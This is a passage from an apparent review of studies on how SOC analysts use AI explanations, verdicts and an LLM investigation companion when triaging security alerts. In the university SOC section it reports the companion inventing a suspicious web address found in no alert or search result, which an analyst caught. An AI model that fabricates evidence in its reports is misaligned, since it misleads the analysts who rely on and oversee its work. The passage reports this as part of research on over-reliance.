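Queue order may also have affected the results. In the Aware group, the wrongly cleared email always came after the first five, at position 15.5 on average, compared with 13 in the Control group. The Aware analysts may have stopped expecting another attack, because they had seen four malicious emails among the first five and then a long run of harmless ones. The difference of two or three places is unlikely to have made them much more tired.

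The Blind group's error rates could settle this, because that group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts. If it missed about 17% of the wrongly cleared emails, the verdict, rationale and notice caused the extra errors. If it missed 40%, the order caused most of them. Bono uses this group only to divide up the productivity gain, and neither the results nor the appendices give its error rates.

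Analysts also had no option to escalate. In a SOC, an analyst who was unsure about a "not malicious" verdict could pass the email to Tier 2, and some of the 26 analysts who missed an attack might have done so. Rajhans's participants couldn't escalate either. Chowdhury and Tanvir noted in January 2026 that there was little empirical work on how different trust signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate, particularly where one type of error is far more serious than the other.

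Another large trial tested a tool that combined even more elements. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience to investigate two escalated alerts, either by hand or with a platform from the company Dropzone AI. One alert concerned an Amazon storage bucket and the other failed logins to Microsoft's Entra ID. Researchers scored the answers against ideal responses modelled on experts' work. People using the platform were 22% more accurate on one alert and 29% on the other, and finished 45% and 61% faster. The manual group's reports became 27% less detailed during the study, while the AI group's stayed as detailed or improved slightly.

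Dropzone supported the project, although the Alliance says the company had no influence over the content. A larger problem is that the platform gathers evidence as well as explaining its conclusions, so the gains may have come mostly from the automated searches. The Alliance's announcement also includes no results for cases in which the platform was wrong. If it was right about both alerts, analysts could have appeared to perform very well by accepting everything it displayed.

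### The same verdict with different explanations

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need to keep the verdict the same and change only what accompanies it. Rajhans came closer to this than Bono did. In Rajhans's study, 24 analysts and students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four formats, classifying each alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Two senior SOC analysts had checked the answer key.

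The confidence display used bars and colours on a continuous scale. The written rationale gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion, always in that order, in two or three sentences. The counterfactual stated how a different condition would have changed the result, for example that the alert would be less urgent if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. It sometimes included sliders for testing other changes. The hybrid displayed a confidence bar and let participants open a written rationale beneath it.

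| Format | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The hybrid looks best, since it had the highest accuracy and took less effort than the counterfactual, although its lead in accuracy over the counterfactual was not significant. This is slightly surprising because the hybrid combines the two formats that did worst alone. It may have done better because people pay more attention to a rationale they have to open. The formats rank in the same order on trust as on accuracy, so in this study, choosing the format with the highest trust score would have meant choosing the most accurate one. But the trust scores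 don't measure how well calibrated people's trust was.

The ranking is doubtful for several reasons. The average participant got 2.6 of four alerts right with the confidence display and 3.3 of four with the hybrid, a difference of less than one alert. Rajhans rotated the order of the formats but doesn't describe rotating the alerts among them, so the hybrid may have had easier ones. The reported statistics also imply that, once general differences between people and formats are removed, individual scores typically varied by only about 9 percentage points. That is surprisingly little, given that a single alert changes a person's score by 25 points.

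Rajhans had no condition without explanations, so even the hybrid's 82% might be no better than what participants would have achieved with the verdict alone. Rajhans also doesn't report results separately for correct and wrong AI recommendations. The paper says novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, which would be an important finding, but it gives no error rates to support this. It describes junior analysts as the group most likely to over-trust written rationales, yet its design guidelines recommend those rationales as the main format for them, with the counterfactual as a second step.

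A newer experiment did include a condition without explanations. In *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*, Poinkar and Kazi (2026) gave 24 professional analysts 30 alerts in each of three conditions: the classifier's label alone, the label with SHAP scores, and the label with both SHAP scores and a counterfactual. The alerts were an equal mix of real attacks, false alarms and borderline cases.

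Analysts were more accurate with either type of explanation than with the label alone, and adding the counterfactual raised accuracy by a further 7.3%. Average time fell from 47.3 seconds with the label to 15.4 with SHAP and 8.2 with both. Poinkar and Kazi suggest that counterfactuals help analysts settle ambiguous alerts, but it is odd that analysts finished almost twice as fast when they had more to read. Rajhans found the opposite, with counterfactuals taking the longest.

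Practice may explain the speed. Poinkar and Kazi don't give the order in which analysts met the conditions, and if everyone began with the label alone and ended with the full display, practice alone would have made them quickest at the end. Analysts may also have sped up because they stopped checking the labels. The paper reports an F1 of 96.0% for analysts with the tool and 97.9% for the classifier by itself. The two figures probably come from different sets of alerts, but analysts who accepted each label at a glance could have produced a similar result. The study reports no planted errors and no separate results for incorrect labels.

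Poinkar and Kazi measured trust calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. An analyst who is 90% sure that the clerk's login is malicious scores 0.01 if it is and 0.81 if it isn't, so lower is better. Unlike Rajhans's trust scores, the Brier score compares confidence with the truth. The counterfactual improved the score by 0.089, but some of that improvement must come from analysts giving more right answers rather than better judging when to trust the label.

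The wording of an explanation may matter as well as its format. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had analysts and people with related technical experience triage a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Participants were more likely to accept recommendations in assertive language than hedged ones, and several mentioned the tool's tone when justifying a decision. Those who met a misleading recommendation early tended to keep overriding the tool even after it improved, while others checked its output less and less before accepting it.

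However, the experiment has a basic flaw. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the tool behaving in the same way, so assertive and hedged wording must have accompanied different alerts. The alerts themselves may have caused the difference in acceptance. It is also unclear how only some participants could have encountered an early error, unless the others failed to notice it. Malamas and Koutras don't give the number of participants or the size of either effect in their account of the method and results. A better test would show every participant the same wrong verdict, worded at random as either "This login is malicious" or "This login may be malicious".

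### Evidence without a recommendation

All of these designs give people a verdict and are meant to help them judge it. An alternative is to withhold the verdict and show the evidence for and against each possibility. For the Leeds and Singapore login, the unknown device and the new forwarding rule might point to a stolen account, while the correct one-time code and a colleague's earlier login through the same Singapore VPN might count against it. The analyst would have to weigh this evidence because there would be no verdict to accept.

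ContextBuddy, a research prototype from 2025, applies this idea to security alerts. It learns which contextual information analysts used in past investigations and suggests relevant context for new alerts. In a study with 13 people who were not security experts, it displayed evidence for and against each class without recommending one. With a single round of suggestions, participants' accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time they needed fell by 24%.

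The result is promising, since the tool made people faster and more accurate without giving them an answer to copy. But non-experts don't know which context to look up, so they had more to gain than an experienced Tier 2 analyst would. The tool also both chose the context and arranged it for and against each class, so participants might have improved as much with a plain list of the right facts. A tool that selects evidence can still mislead people. If it left out the forwarding rule, a balanced layout would make the clerk's login look safer than it was.

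*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches more carefully, though with a word puzzle instead of alerts. Its 290 participants from the UK public looked at sets of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and decided whether a given theme was present. The researchers prepared the AI's output in advance with GPT-4, set its accuracy to 70%, and kept it the same for everyone. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

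Benk and Miller randomly assigned people to one of five conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. People given only evidence and uncertainty took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation. This is consistent with the time saved by ContextBuddy, whose users would otherwise have had to find the relevant context themselves.

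To see what accuracy was hiding, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts and *F* is the share of false themes that they accept, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means that the person demands more evidence before saying yes.

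The groups did not differ significantly in d′, but recommendations lowered c. Compared with people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower for those given only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those also given an explanation. It was 0.09 lower for those given only evidence, which was not a statistically significant difference. Recommendations therefore made people more willing to accept that a theme was present, especially when they came with an explanation. Participants with more knowledge of the task discriminated better, but knowledge had no significant effect on c. Even these participants were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about senior analysts.

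Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. That seems too negative, because people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme (c was 1.16, where 0 is neutral). A shift towards neutral could be an improvement if missed themes had serious consequences. The advantage of evidence alone is also less certain than the summary suggests. The estimated effect of evidence alone on c was only 0.10 smaller than that of a plain recommendation, and Benk and Miller report no direct test of the difference.

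The method is still useful for interpreting the Microsoft trial. Bono didn't calculate these measures, but the published error rates are enough to estimate them. Here *H* is the share of malicious emails that analysts called malicious, and *F* is the share of harmless emails that they called malicious.

| Emails | Group | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the agent | Control | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1.34 | −0.28 |
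| Cleared by the agent | Aware | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Flagged by the agent | Control | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| Flagged by the agent | Aware | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.07 | −0.64 |

Among the cleared emails, the Aware analysts were no better than the Control group at telling malicious emails from harmless ones, and they needed much more evidence before calling an email malicious. Among the flagged emails, the two groups again told them apart about equally well, but the Aware analysts needed slightly less evidence than the Control group. The Aware group was more accurate overall because it followed verdicts that were usually right.

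These estimates are rough, because each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind and the queue order may have affected them. But a rationale that helped analysts check the agent's work should have made wrong verdicts easier to distinguish from right ones, raising d′ within both sets of emails. There is no clear sign that it did.

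## Explanations observed in working security operations centres

In an experiment, analysts have time set aside for the task and usually realise that the explanation matters to somebody. At work, they can ignore it. Unlike experiments, field studies can therefore examine whether analysts use explanations at all when they have a queue of alerts to clear.

### The Sandia deployment

Nyre-Yu and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, ran an early field test with their team of 11 working analysts. A classifier judged whether files such as PDFs were malicious, and its verdict already appeared on the analysts' main screen. The researchers added a tool based on TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. For each file, it ranked the ten features that most influenced the verdict, with red bars for features that pointed towards "malicious" and green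 bars for "benign".

To avoid interrupting anyone, the researchers added code that recorded when an analyst clicked on or hovered over an explanation. They combined these records with existing logs of who had viewed each alert and whether anyone had promoted it for deeper investigation. The data cover 36 days before the tool was introduced and 43 days after. In that time the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them.

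Analysts opened an explanation in two of the nine promoted cases before the new tool was introduced and in two of the eight after. The team already had an older explanation display, so this comparison is between two ways of presenting explanations, and analysts mostly ignored both. The published counts leave out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted, which would probably include any malicious file the classifier had wrongly cleared.

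The analysts' conclusions matched the classifier's verdict in 15 of the 17 cases. In one of the other two, the classifier had returned "uncertain". In the other, analysts disagreed with a "benign" verdict, and nobody had opened the explanation. Analysts promoted ten files even though they agreed with the "benign" verdicts, presumably because they reached that conclusion only after investigating. A log of promotions alone would have made those ten cases look like disagreements with the AI.

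The only clear result from Nyre-Yu and colleagues' study is that analysts rarely used the explanations, opening them in just four cases. With so few cases, and with agreement with the classifier measured instead of accuracy, the data can't support their conclusion that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. Cases with an opened explanation stayed open for 85 minutes on average before the new tool was introduced and 724 minutes afterwards, but each average comes from two cases, and one of the later ones stayed open for about a day. Only one analyst completed the questionnaire on trust and satisfaction.

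Some of the reasons for not using the tool are easy to fix. It was in a collapsed menu in a separate file-scanning program, away from the screen where analysts recorded their decisions. The researchers held a one-day training session, but some analysts missed it and later gave that as their reason for not using the tool.

Other reasons concern the job itself. The classifier was one of several detection methods, and they often contradicted each other because automated tools had already dealt with the easy cases. Working out why one method gave its result was a slow way to find out whether a file was malicious, especially when analysts could inspect the file directly. Similarly, an analyst reviewing the clerk's login would do better to look for a forwarding rule than to study why the model added 0.25 for a new country.

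Nyre-Yu and colleagues also think the analysts already trusted the classifier, so an explanation meant to build trust had little to add. This is plausible, but they inferred it only from the analysts' behaviour.

### Explanations for the people who maintain the model

Analysts at Sandia were not responsible for checking the model, so the researchers interviewed three people who trained it or supported that work. These model maintainers look for wrong predictions, decide whether the files were malicious, and add useful examples to the training data. They were more interested in the explanations than the analysts were, because knowing which features contributed to a wrong prediction helps them fix the model.

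Even they found the display incomplete. All three wanted to know how confident the model was. They also said that analysts might not understand feature names such as "pdf text keyword view", and that the display did not show what in the file had triggered a feature. To check a high score, an analyst had to open the file in another program and search for the cause.

The interviews also revealed a possible problem with feedback. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, but the analysts tended to agree with the model. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict and the maintainer treats that decision as ground truth, the mistake could enter the training data as if a human had confirmed it. Maintainers sometimes repeated the analysis themselves, which would catch some of these errors.

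*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes similar difficulties at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, with a tool for analysts who test software. A neural network classified Python files by whether they contained machine-learning code, and SHAP and LIME highlighted the words that had counted for or against each classification. The researchers used both methods partly to see how people would react when the explanations differed.

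Disagreements between SHAP and LIME became the biggest problem. SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the verdict while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. The two methods calculate importance differently, so they can disagree even when both work as designed. Users had no way to know which to believe. Some also expected the highlighting to retrain the model and correct its mistakes. Users found it tedious to inspect highlighted words file by file and wanted a higher-level explanation that wouldn't interrupt their work.

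One user asked whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all sorts of Python programs. That question is useful to a developer, but it doesn't help an analyst decide what to do with the file. Suh and colleagues based their account on demonstrations to sponsors and likely users, with no formal evaluation, so it can't establish how common these reactions are. It does suggest that moving the Sandia tool to the main screen would not have been enough.

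### What analysts ask for when they can ask for anything

The Sandia analysts received explanations they hadn't requested, whereas analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems for attacks, could ask an LLM whatever they liked. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 of eSentire's analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

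About 31% of the queries were about commands, often phrased as "what does this do?". Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about code or search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and those came from seven analysts.

Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence they can interpret for themselves. They recommend that investigation tools show log excerpts and related attack techniques by default and omit the verdict. Their conclusion fits what analysts say in interviews, and it is more persuasive than interview evidence because the analysts made their requests while doing real work.

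Analysts in this setting had little reason to ask GPT-4 for verdicts. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain an unfamiliar command, but it couldn't check whether a particular employee was using a VPN. Analysts may have rarely asked for verdicts because they understood these limits, and they might behave differently with a system that had already searched the logs.

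Analysts could also receive a judgement without requesting one. Singh and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations of commands often described what someone was probably trying to do, pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended further action. An analyst who asked "what does this do?" might have learned that the command looked like an attack. The researchers coded the queries in detail but not the answers, so the 4% measures how often analysts explicitly asked for verdicts and is little evidence of how often they received or relied on them.

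Use was voluntary and very uneven. One analyst sent roughly 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in the low-use group. The two most common kinds of task stayed the same when the researchers excluded the heaviest users. Daily queries rose from fewer than ten in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. The researchers had no data on speed or accuracy, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether any of these conversations led to better decisions.

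The contrast with Sandia probably has a lot to do with what the AI was explaining. TreeSHAP explained the classifier's verdict, whereas GPT-4 mostly explained evidence that the analyst had to understand anyway. Analysts can be very interested in explanations of the evidence even when they have almost no interest in why a classifier reached its verdict.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of South Florida, combined the two by building an agent that investigated alerts and wrote up its evidence and verdict. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, they spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where most analysts were students working 10 to 20 hours a week. Two of the researchers trained as Tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts. They designed the agent, which they call a companion, around that work, and other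 analysts used it for the last four months.

An analyst gives the companion a ticket, which is the SOC's record of an alert. The companion looks up outside addresses in reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine involved, and tries to identify the machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and supporting evidence. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them. The analyst can question, correct or ignore the companion, and remains responsible for the report that closes the ticket.

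The analysis covers 108 tickets that six analysts put through the companion between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the tickets. Analysts reused the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), essentially word for word on 35 and in part on 63. They wrote their own report on the other ten.

The researchers also calculated a reuse score by comparing the words in the draft with those in the final report. The median was 96.7%, but low scores overstate reuse, because a report written from scratch still scores about 50% by mentioning the same addresses, machines and alert names. A safer summary is that 59 of the 108 reports scored at least 95% and 28 scored below 75%. Analysts tended to keep a draft nearly whole or replace most of it.

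### Making the evidence easier to check

For the first four weeks, analysts hardly used the companion. Its drafts reported its search results as text, and analysts did not want to rely on them, although they were correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand, which removed any benefit. Analysts normally attached screenshots from each service to their own reports, so the researchers had the companion open the relevant page during each search and attach a screenshot.

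The screenshot helps because the LLM doesn't produce it. An LLM can write that a reputation service flagged an address without having run the search, and that sentence looks the same as a true one. A screenshot of the service's page, taken by separate software, is much better evidence that the search happened and of what it returned.

In July the researchers also revised the standing instructions that told the companion how to work and write, but they changed only the layout of the report. Analysts could already write their own instructions, and many preferred to. The table gives reuse scores for the same 108 tickets, divided first by whether the companion attached screenshots and then by which instructions it followed.

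| Version of the companion | Tickets | Median reuse | Mean reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screenshots | 3 | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| After screenshots | 105 | 96.7% | 86.1% |
| Original instructions | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised instructions | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Analyst's own instructions | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Three tickets are far too few for a baseline, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge. The change in how often analysts chose the companion is more convincing, from about 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. After the change, analysts kept at least some of its screenshots on 95 of 105 tickets.

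Banstola and colleagues attribute the change mainly to verifiability, meaning that analysts could confirm a result without repeating the work. Convenience may also explain it, since analysts needed screenshots for their reports anyway and the companion now supplied them. An analyst who pasted in a screenshot without looking at it would have saved even more time than one who checked it. Screenshots also can't reveal a search that the companion should have run but didn't. For the clerk's login, a genuine screenshot of a clean reputation page for the Singapore address would not reveal a missed forwarding rule.

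The figures for the instructions are harder to interpret. The original version stayed in use after the revision, so those rows are not a simple before-and-after comparison, and analysts who wrote their own instructions may already have liked the companion more. Reuse should also rise almost automatically when an analyst specifies the layout, because the draft then resembles the report the analyst would have written. The result is good evidence that adjustable formats save editing, but weak evidence that analysts trusted the content more, as the paper's summary suggests they did.

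*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar course of events in a multinational company's SOC, where two researchers spent six months working with 18 security staff. Analysts disliked the researchers' first tool for writing log searches because it relied mostly on a vendor's examples and filled in generic or invented values. They used it more after the researchers added a separate box for pasting in logs and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work. A companion tool for incident reports had to flag missing information instead of guessing. The account is qualitative, and it shares two authors with the university study, so it is not fully independent support.

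### Accepting the text and accepting the verdict

Analysts reused the companion's text much more often than they accepted its judgement. They kept its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the 34 tickets where they removed the recommended action, they usually left the investigation almost intact, with a median reuse score of 94.2%.

Many of these changes came from local knowledge. The companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of web address that lets people reach a private machine from outside. Attackers use such addresses, but so do students, and the analysts knew this was ordinary on a university network. Analysts complain in interviews about missing context of this kind.

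On seven tickets the companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a definite mistake by the companion. An alert had cited known malware as background, and the companion wrote as if the malware were on the user's machine. The other six could reasonably have been judged malicious or benign. On another ticket the companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

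Banstola and colleagues think this behaviour eases the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The deleted recommendations do show that analysts read at least some drafts critically. But the published counts imply that analysts changed verdicts almost entirely in one direction. Of the 36 verdicts they changed, they made 34 less serious and two more serious. They kept all 38 of the companion's benign verdicts.

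Those 38 decisions may all have been right, because most alerts are harmless. But over-reliance would do the most damage, and be hardest to see, in decisions like these. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often missed attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. The university study had no planted errors and no independent check of closed tickets, so it can't show whether its analysts would have done better.

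The SOC's managers gave access only to analysts with at least six months' experience in the SOC, to reduce the chance of missed mistakes. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion and may have avoided unusual ones. Both precautions make sense for a new tool, but they mean we can't use the 91% reuse rate to predict what would happen if a SOC required every new recruit to use the companion on every alert.

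### How much time the companion saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They measured the time from loading a ticket to closing it, but had no comparable record for manual work, so they used each analyst's own estimate as the baseline, given in an interview before using the companion.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with companion | Own estimate for manual work |
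|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes; up to an hour for a new type of alert |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine; 20–30 if complex |

The measured times include interruptions, so they probably overstate the work involved. Even so, A5's figures show a saving only if most of that analyst's tickets were complex. All three said afterwards that the companion saved time, and A2 said it left more time for analysis.

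In an earlier test, reported in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026), the two embedded researchers processed eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the companion. Seven of the eight took less time with the companion. The paper reports an average time saving of about 40%, but the listed times add up to a saving of 36%.

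The order mattered a great deal, because whoever processed a ticket a second time already knew the case. Grouping the published times by order gives these averages:

| Order | By hand | With companion |
|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Companion first (4 tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

The fairest comparison uses only the first attempt at each ticket. These attempts took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the companion, a 37% reduction. This is close to the analysts' own estimates, which makes a real saving more plausible. But the comparison includes only four tickets in each group, and the people who worked on them had built the tool.

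### What the logs leave unknown

The field studies mostly rely on records of opening, reuse and closure. These records don't require analysts to stop work or describe their own behaviour accurately, but each type leaves out something important.

| Record | What researchers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst opened the explanation | It was on the screen | Whether the analyst read it, understood it or changed their mind because of it |
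| No one opened the explanation | The team decided without it | Whether they overlooked it, distrusted it or had better evidence |
| An analyst reused the text | The analyst was willing to file it | Whether the analyst checked it and whether its reasons were right |
| An analyst closed the alert | Work on it stopped | Whether it was harmless |

More detailed logs can narrow some of these gaps. A record that an analyst opened the device register before accepting the verdict on the clerk's login would suggest that the analyst checked it, although they might have opened the register for another reason. Logs still can't establish whether the final decision was right. To find out, someone has to reinvestigate a sample of alerts, including some that both the AI and the analyst considered harmless, without seeing the AI's output. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo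 some of their tickets.

Those analysts would need to judge the reasons as well as the verdict. Their ability to do this would depend on how well they understand alerts from their own SOC.

### When analysts have to give the reasons

Moosmann and colleagues tested this in April 2025 by having 12 analysts judge and explain six cases from their own SOC, which used no AI for triage. The cases were several weeks old, so that the analysts wouldn't remember them. They had their usual tools and access, and a sheet of key information.

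| Case | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for security weaknesses | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted developer traffic | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection check | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated traffic from a Wi-Fi device | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script in quarantine | 10 | 4 |

The decisions add up to 60 correct out of 72. The explanations add up to 23, although the paper's overall total is 22. Moosmann and colleagues use that total to give three different success rates for explanations:

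- 31% is 22 of all 72 decisions.
- 37% is 22 of the 60 correct decisions.
- 39% is 22 of the 57 correct decisions for which the analyst wrote an explanation.

The 37% figure best describes how often a right answer came with the right reason. The paper's summary presents 39% as the share of all explanations provided, but it excludes nine that analysts gave for wrong decisions. Including them lowers the share to 33% (22 of 66). The conclusion is the same with all three figures.

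Three researchers graded the analysts' explanations, agreeing on 82% of their initial judgements and settling the rest by discussion. They wanted a reason that would help another analyst, so repeating the name of the alert didn't count. For the developer traffic, they accepted "developer test" but rejected "download Ubuntu", though they admit it was not strictly incorrect. One of the three had initially rejected "developer test" as well. Some analysts may have understood a case but written too little to show it because they were short of time.

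The number of correct decisions is not entirely certain. The paper lists the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the number of correct decisions falls from 60 to 54. Ground truth can therefore be doubtful even when researchers work closely with the SOC that produced the alerts.

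The low scores are still a problem for studies that use analysts to judge AI explanations. An analyst who closes the developer alert because the traffic feels normal has no specific cause to compare with the AI's. If the AI gave the right verdict but wrongly attributed the traffic to a software update, the analyst might rate the explanation highly. Recognising a good reason is usually easier than producing one, so analysts may be better judges than these scores suggest, but Moosmann and colleagues didn't test that.

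Choosing more experienced judges may not solve the problem. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, while another who rated their own SOC skills low gave several good ones. The best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the SOC's register of devices. One of the weakest finished in 18 minutes, was highly confident, and skipped details such as the addresses involved.

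Participants often said that information was missing when nearly all of it was in the logs or the device register. Interviewees' requests for more context may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to find information under pressure. The university companion collected the evidence in one place, which may be a large part of why analysts liked it.

To judge alert explanations, analysts need access to the investigation records, which the Google analysts had when they compared incident summaries. They also need enough time to use the records and, preferably, a verified account of the cause. Researchers can also include some explanations that give a wrong reason for a correct verdict. If analysts rate those as highly as the sound ones, their ratings mainly reflect whether they agree with the verdict.

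## Who takes part and how they are recruited

Few user studies of SOC work are limited to people who work in a SOC. Moosmann and colleagues searched for publications from 2005 to 2025 that mentioned SOCs, explanations, false alarms and some kind of user study. They found 257 documents and ended up with 55 peer-reviewed papers that studied people. Only 14 of the 55 made clear that every participant was a SOC professional. Most of the papers (34) used interviews, and seven ran field exercises.

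The researchers could link only 39 of the 55 papers to a SOC setting, so 14 out of 39, or about a third, is probably a fairer figure. Some of the other papers mixed SOC analysts with other staff or recruited "security professionals" in general. The search also missed some relevant work, such as Eriksson and Grov's interviews about SHAP and LIME, which didn't use the required words for false alarms. The researchers found those interviews only through another paper's references. They also excluded preprints, including the study of eSentire's GPT-4 queries.

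The table compares five studies that describe their participants in some detail.

| Study | Participants | Experience | Who could take part | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosmann and colleagues | 12 | Up to 3 years as SOC analysts; most had 10+ years in IT | Full-time analysts in one SOC | About 3 hours of working time; no reward for doing well |
| Kramer and colleagues | 18 | 12 had 10+ years with security incidents | Google's detection and response team | $350, however far they got |
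| Banstola and colleagues | 6 | At least 6 months in the SOC | Analysts whom managers considered experienced | Took part during normal shifts |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 248 surveyed, 24 interviewed | 1–7 years in a SOC | At least 1 year in a SOC and active in triage or investigation | $15 gift card |
| Bono | 167 | 44 under 1 year, 65 with 1–3 years, 58 with more | Security analysts from outside Microsoft | $15–$85, depending on speed and accuracy |

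Experience is hard to compare across these studies. Most of Moosmann and colleagues' participants were IT veterans, but four had been SOC analysts for less than six months. The background figures may also include two people beyond the 12 participants, because average confidence scores of 2.64 and 2.71 are possible if 14 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 5, but not if 12 did.

Researchers can't easily screen participants by qualification either. A study of 106 SOC job advertisements, presented at an NDSS Symposium workshop in February 2026, found 43 certificates, and employers asked for the most common one in only 22% of the advertisements.

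### One employer's staff

Analysts in a single SOC know their organisation, have access to its records and can work on its real alerts. But a typical SOC has at most ten staff, which is too few for most experiments. Even with 12 analysts, if six accept a planted error, the true rate for similar analysts could plausibly be from 21% to 79%. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the attacks the AI had wrongly cleared when they saw its verdict, and 17% when they didn't. To have a good chance of detecting a gap that large, researchers would need around 40 analysts in each group, assuming one planted error per person.

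Moosmann and colleagues say it would be unfair to criticise their small sample, because so few SOCs agree to take part in research. This is a reasonable defence of the researchers, but it doesn't make their estimates more precise.

Some participants also leave before a study ends. Kramer and colleagues report that at Google, 15 analysts compared summaries and 15 wrote or edited them, but only 13 completed the follow-up survey. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, one of the six analysts left a week after getting access to the AI companion and another left partway through. Student analysts stay only one or two years, so any long study there will lose participants.

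### Professional networks and referrals

Interviewers can recruit beyond a single employer by asking contacts to take part and to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. Thurner and colleagues recruited ten of their 25 interviewees through their industry network, nine through LinkedIn and six through referrals. Rastogi and colleagues used forums, networking sites and referrals, and reached analysts on four continents.

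This route is cheap and usually doesn't require an employer's permission, but it favours people with many contacts and an interest in the topic, as Rastogi and colleagues partly acknowledge. Thurner and colleagues told invitees that their study was about LLMs in SOCs. That helped them find people with relevant experience, but an analyst who had tried an LLM once and given up might have ignored the invitation. Participants can describe their work but usually can't bring their employer's alerts, so the method suits interviews much better than tests of decisions.

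Verifying participants' jobs is another problem. Thurner and colleagues required each person to work in an identifiable SOC. Rastogi and colleagues ran an anonymous survey, which protected respondents but made their jobs hard to check.

Their one-year minimum also excluded beginners, as did the six-month minimum in the university SOC. In Bono's trial, 26% of the analysts had less than a year's experience. Practitioners worry that junior staff are the least able to spot an AI's mistakes, so these minimums exclude the people who may be most likely to over-rely on it.

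### Outside analysts and what they are paid for

Microsoft's economists run many of their experiments on people hired from outside the company. In *Selected Copilot Experiments*, Edelman (2024) calls field experiments the gold standard, but they raise privacy problems and make it hard to measure whether someone's work has improved.

Hiring outsiders can be cheap. Bono's trial paid its 167 participants an average of $45.50 each, or about $7,600 in total, if everyone finished in good faith. Google paid its 18 analysts $6,300 in total. But analysts with no spare time, or whose employers forbid outside work, probably don't sign up. Those who do can judge whether an email looks like phishing, but they lack the local knowledge that analysts rely on at work, such as which suppliers Microsoft deals with and how its staff normally write.

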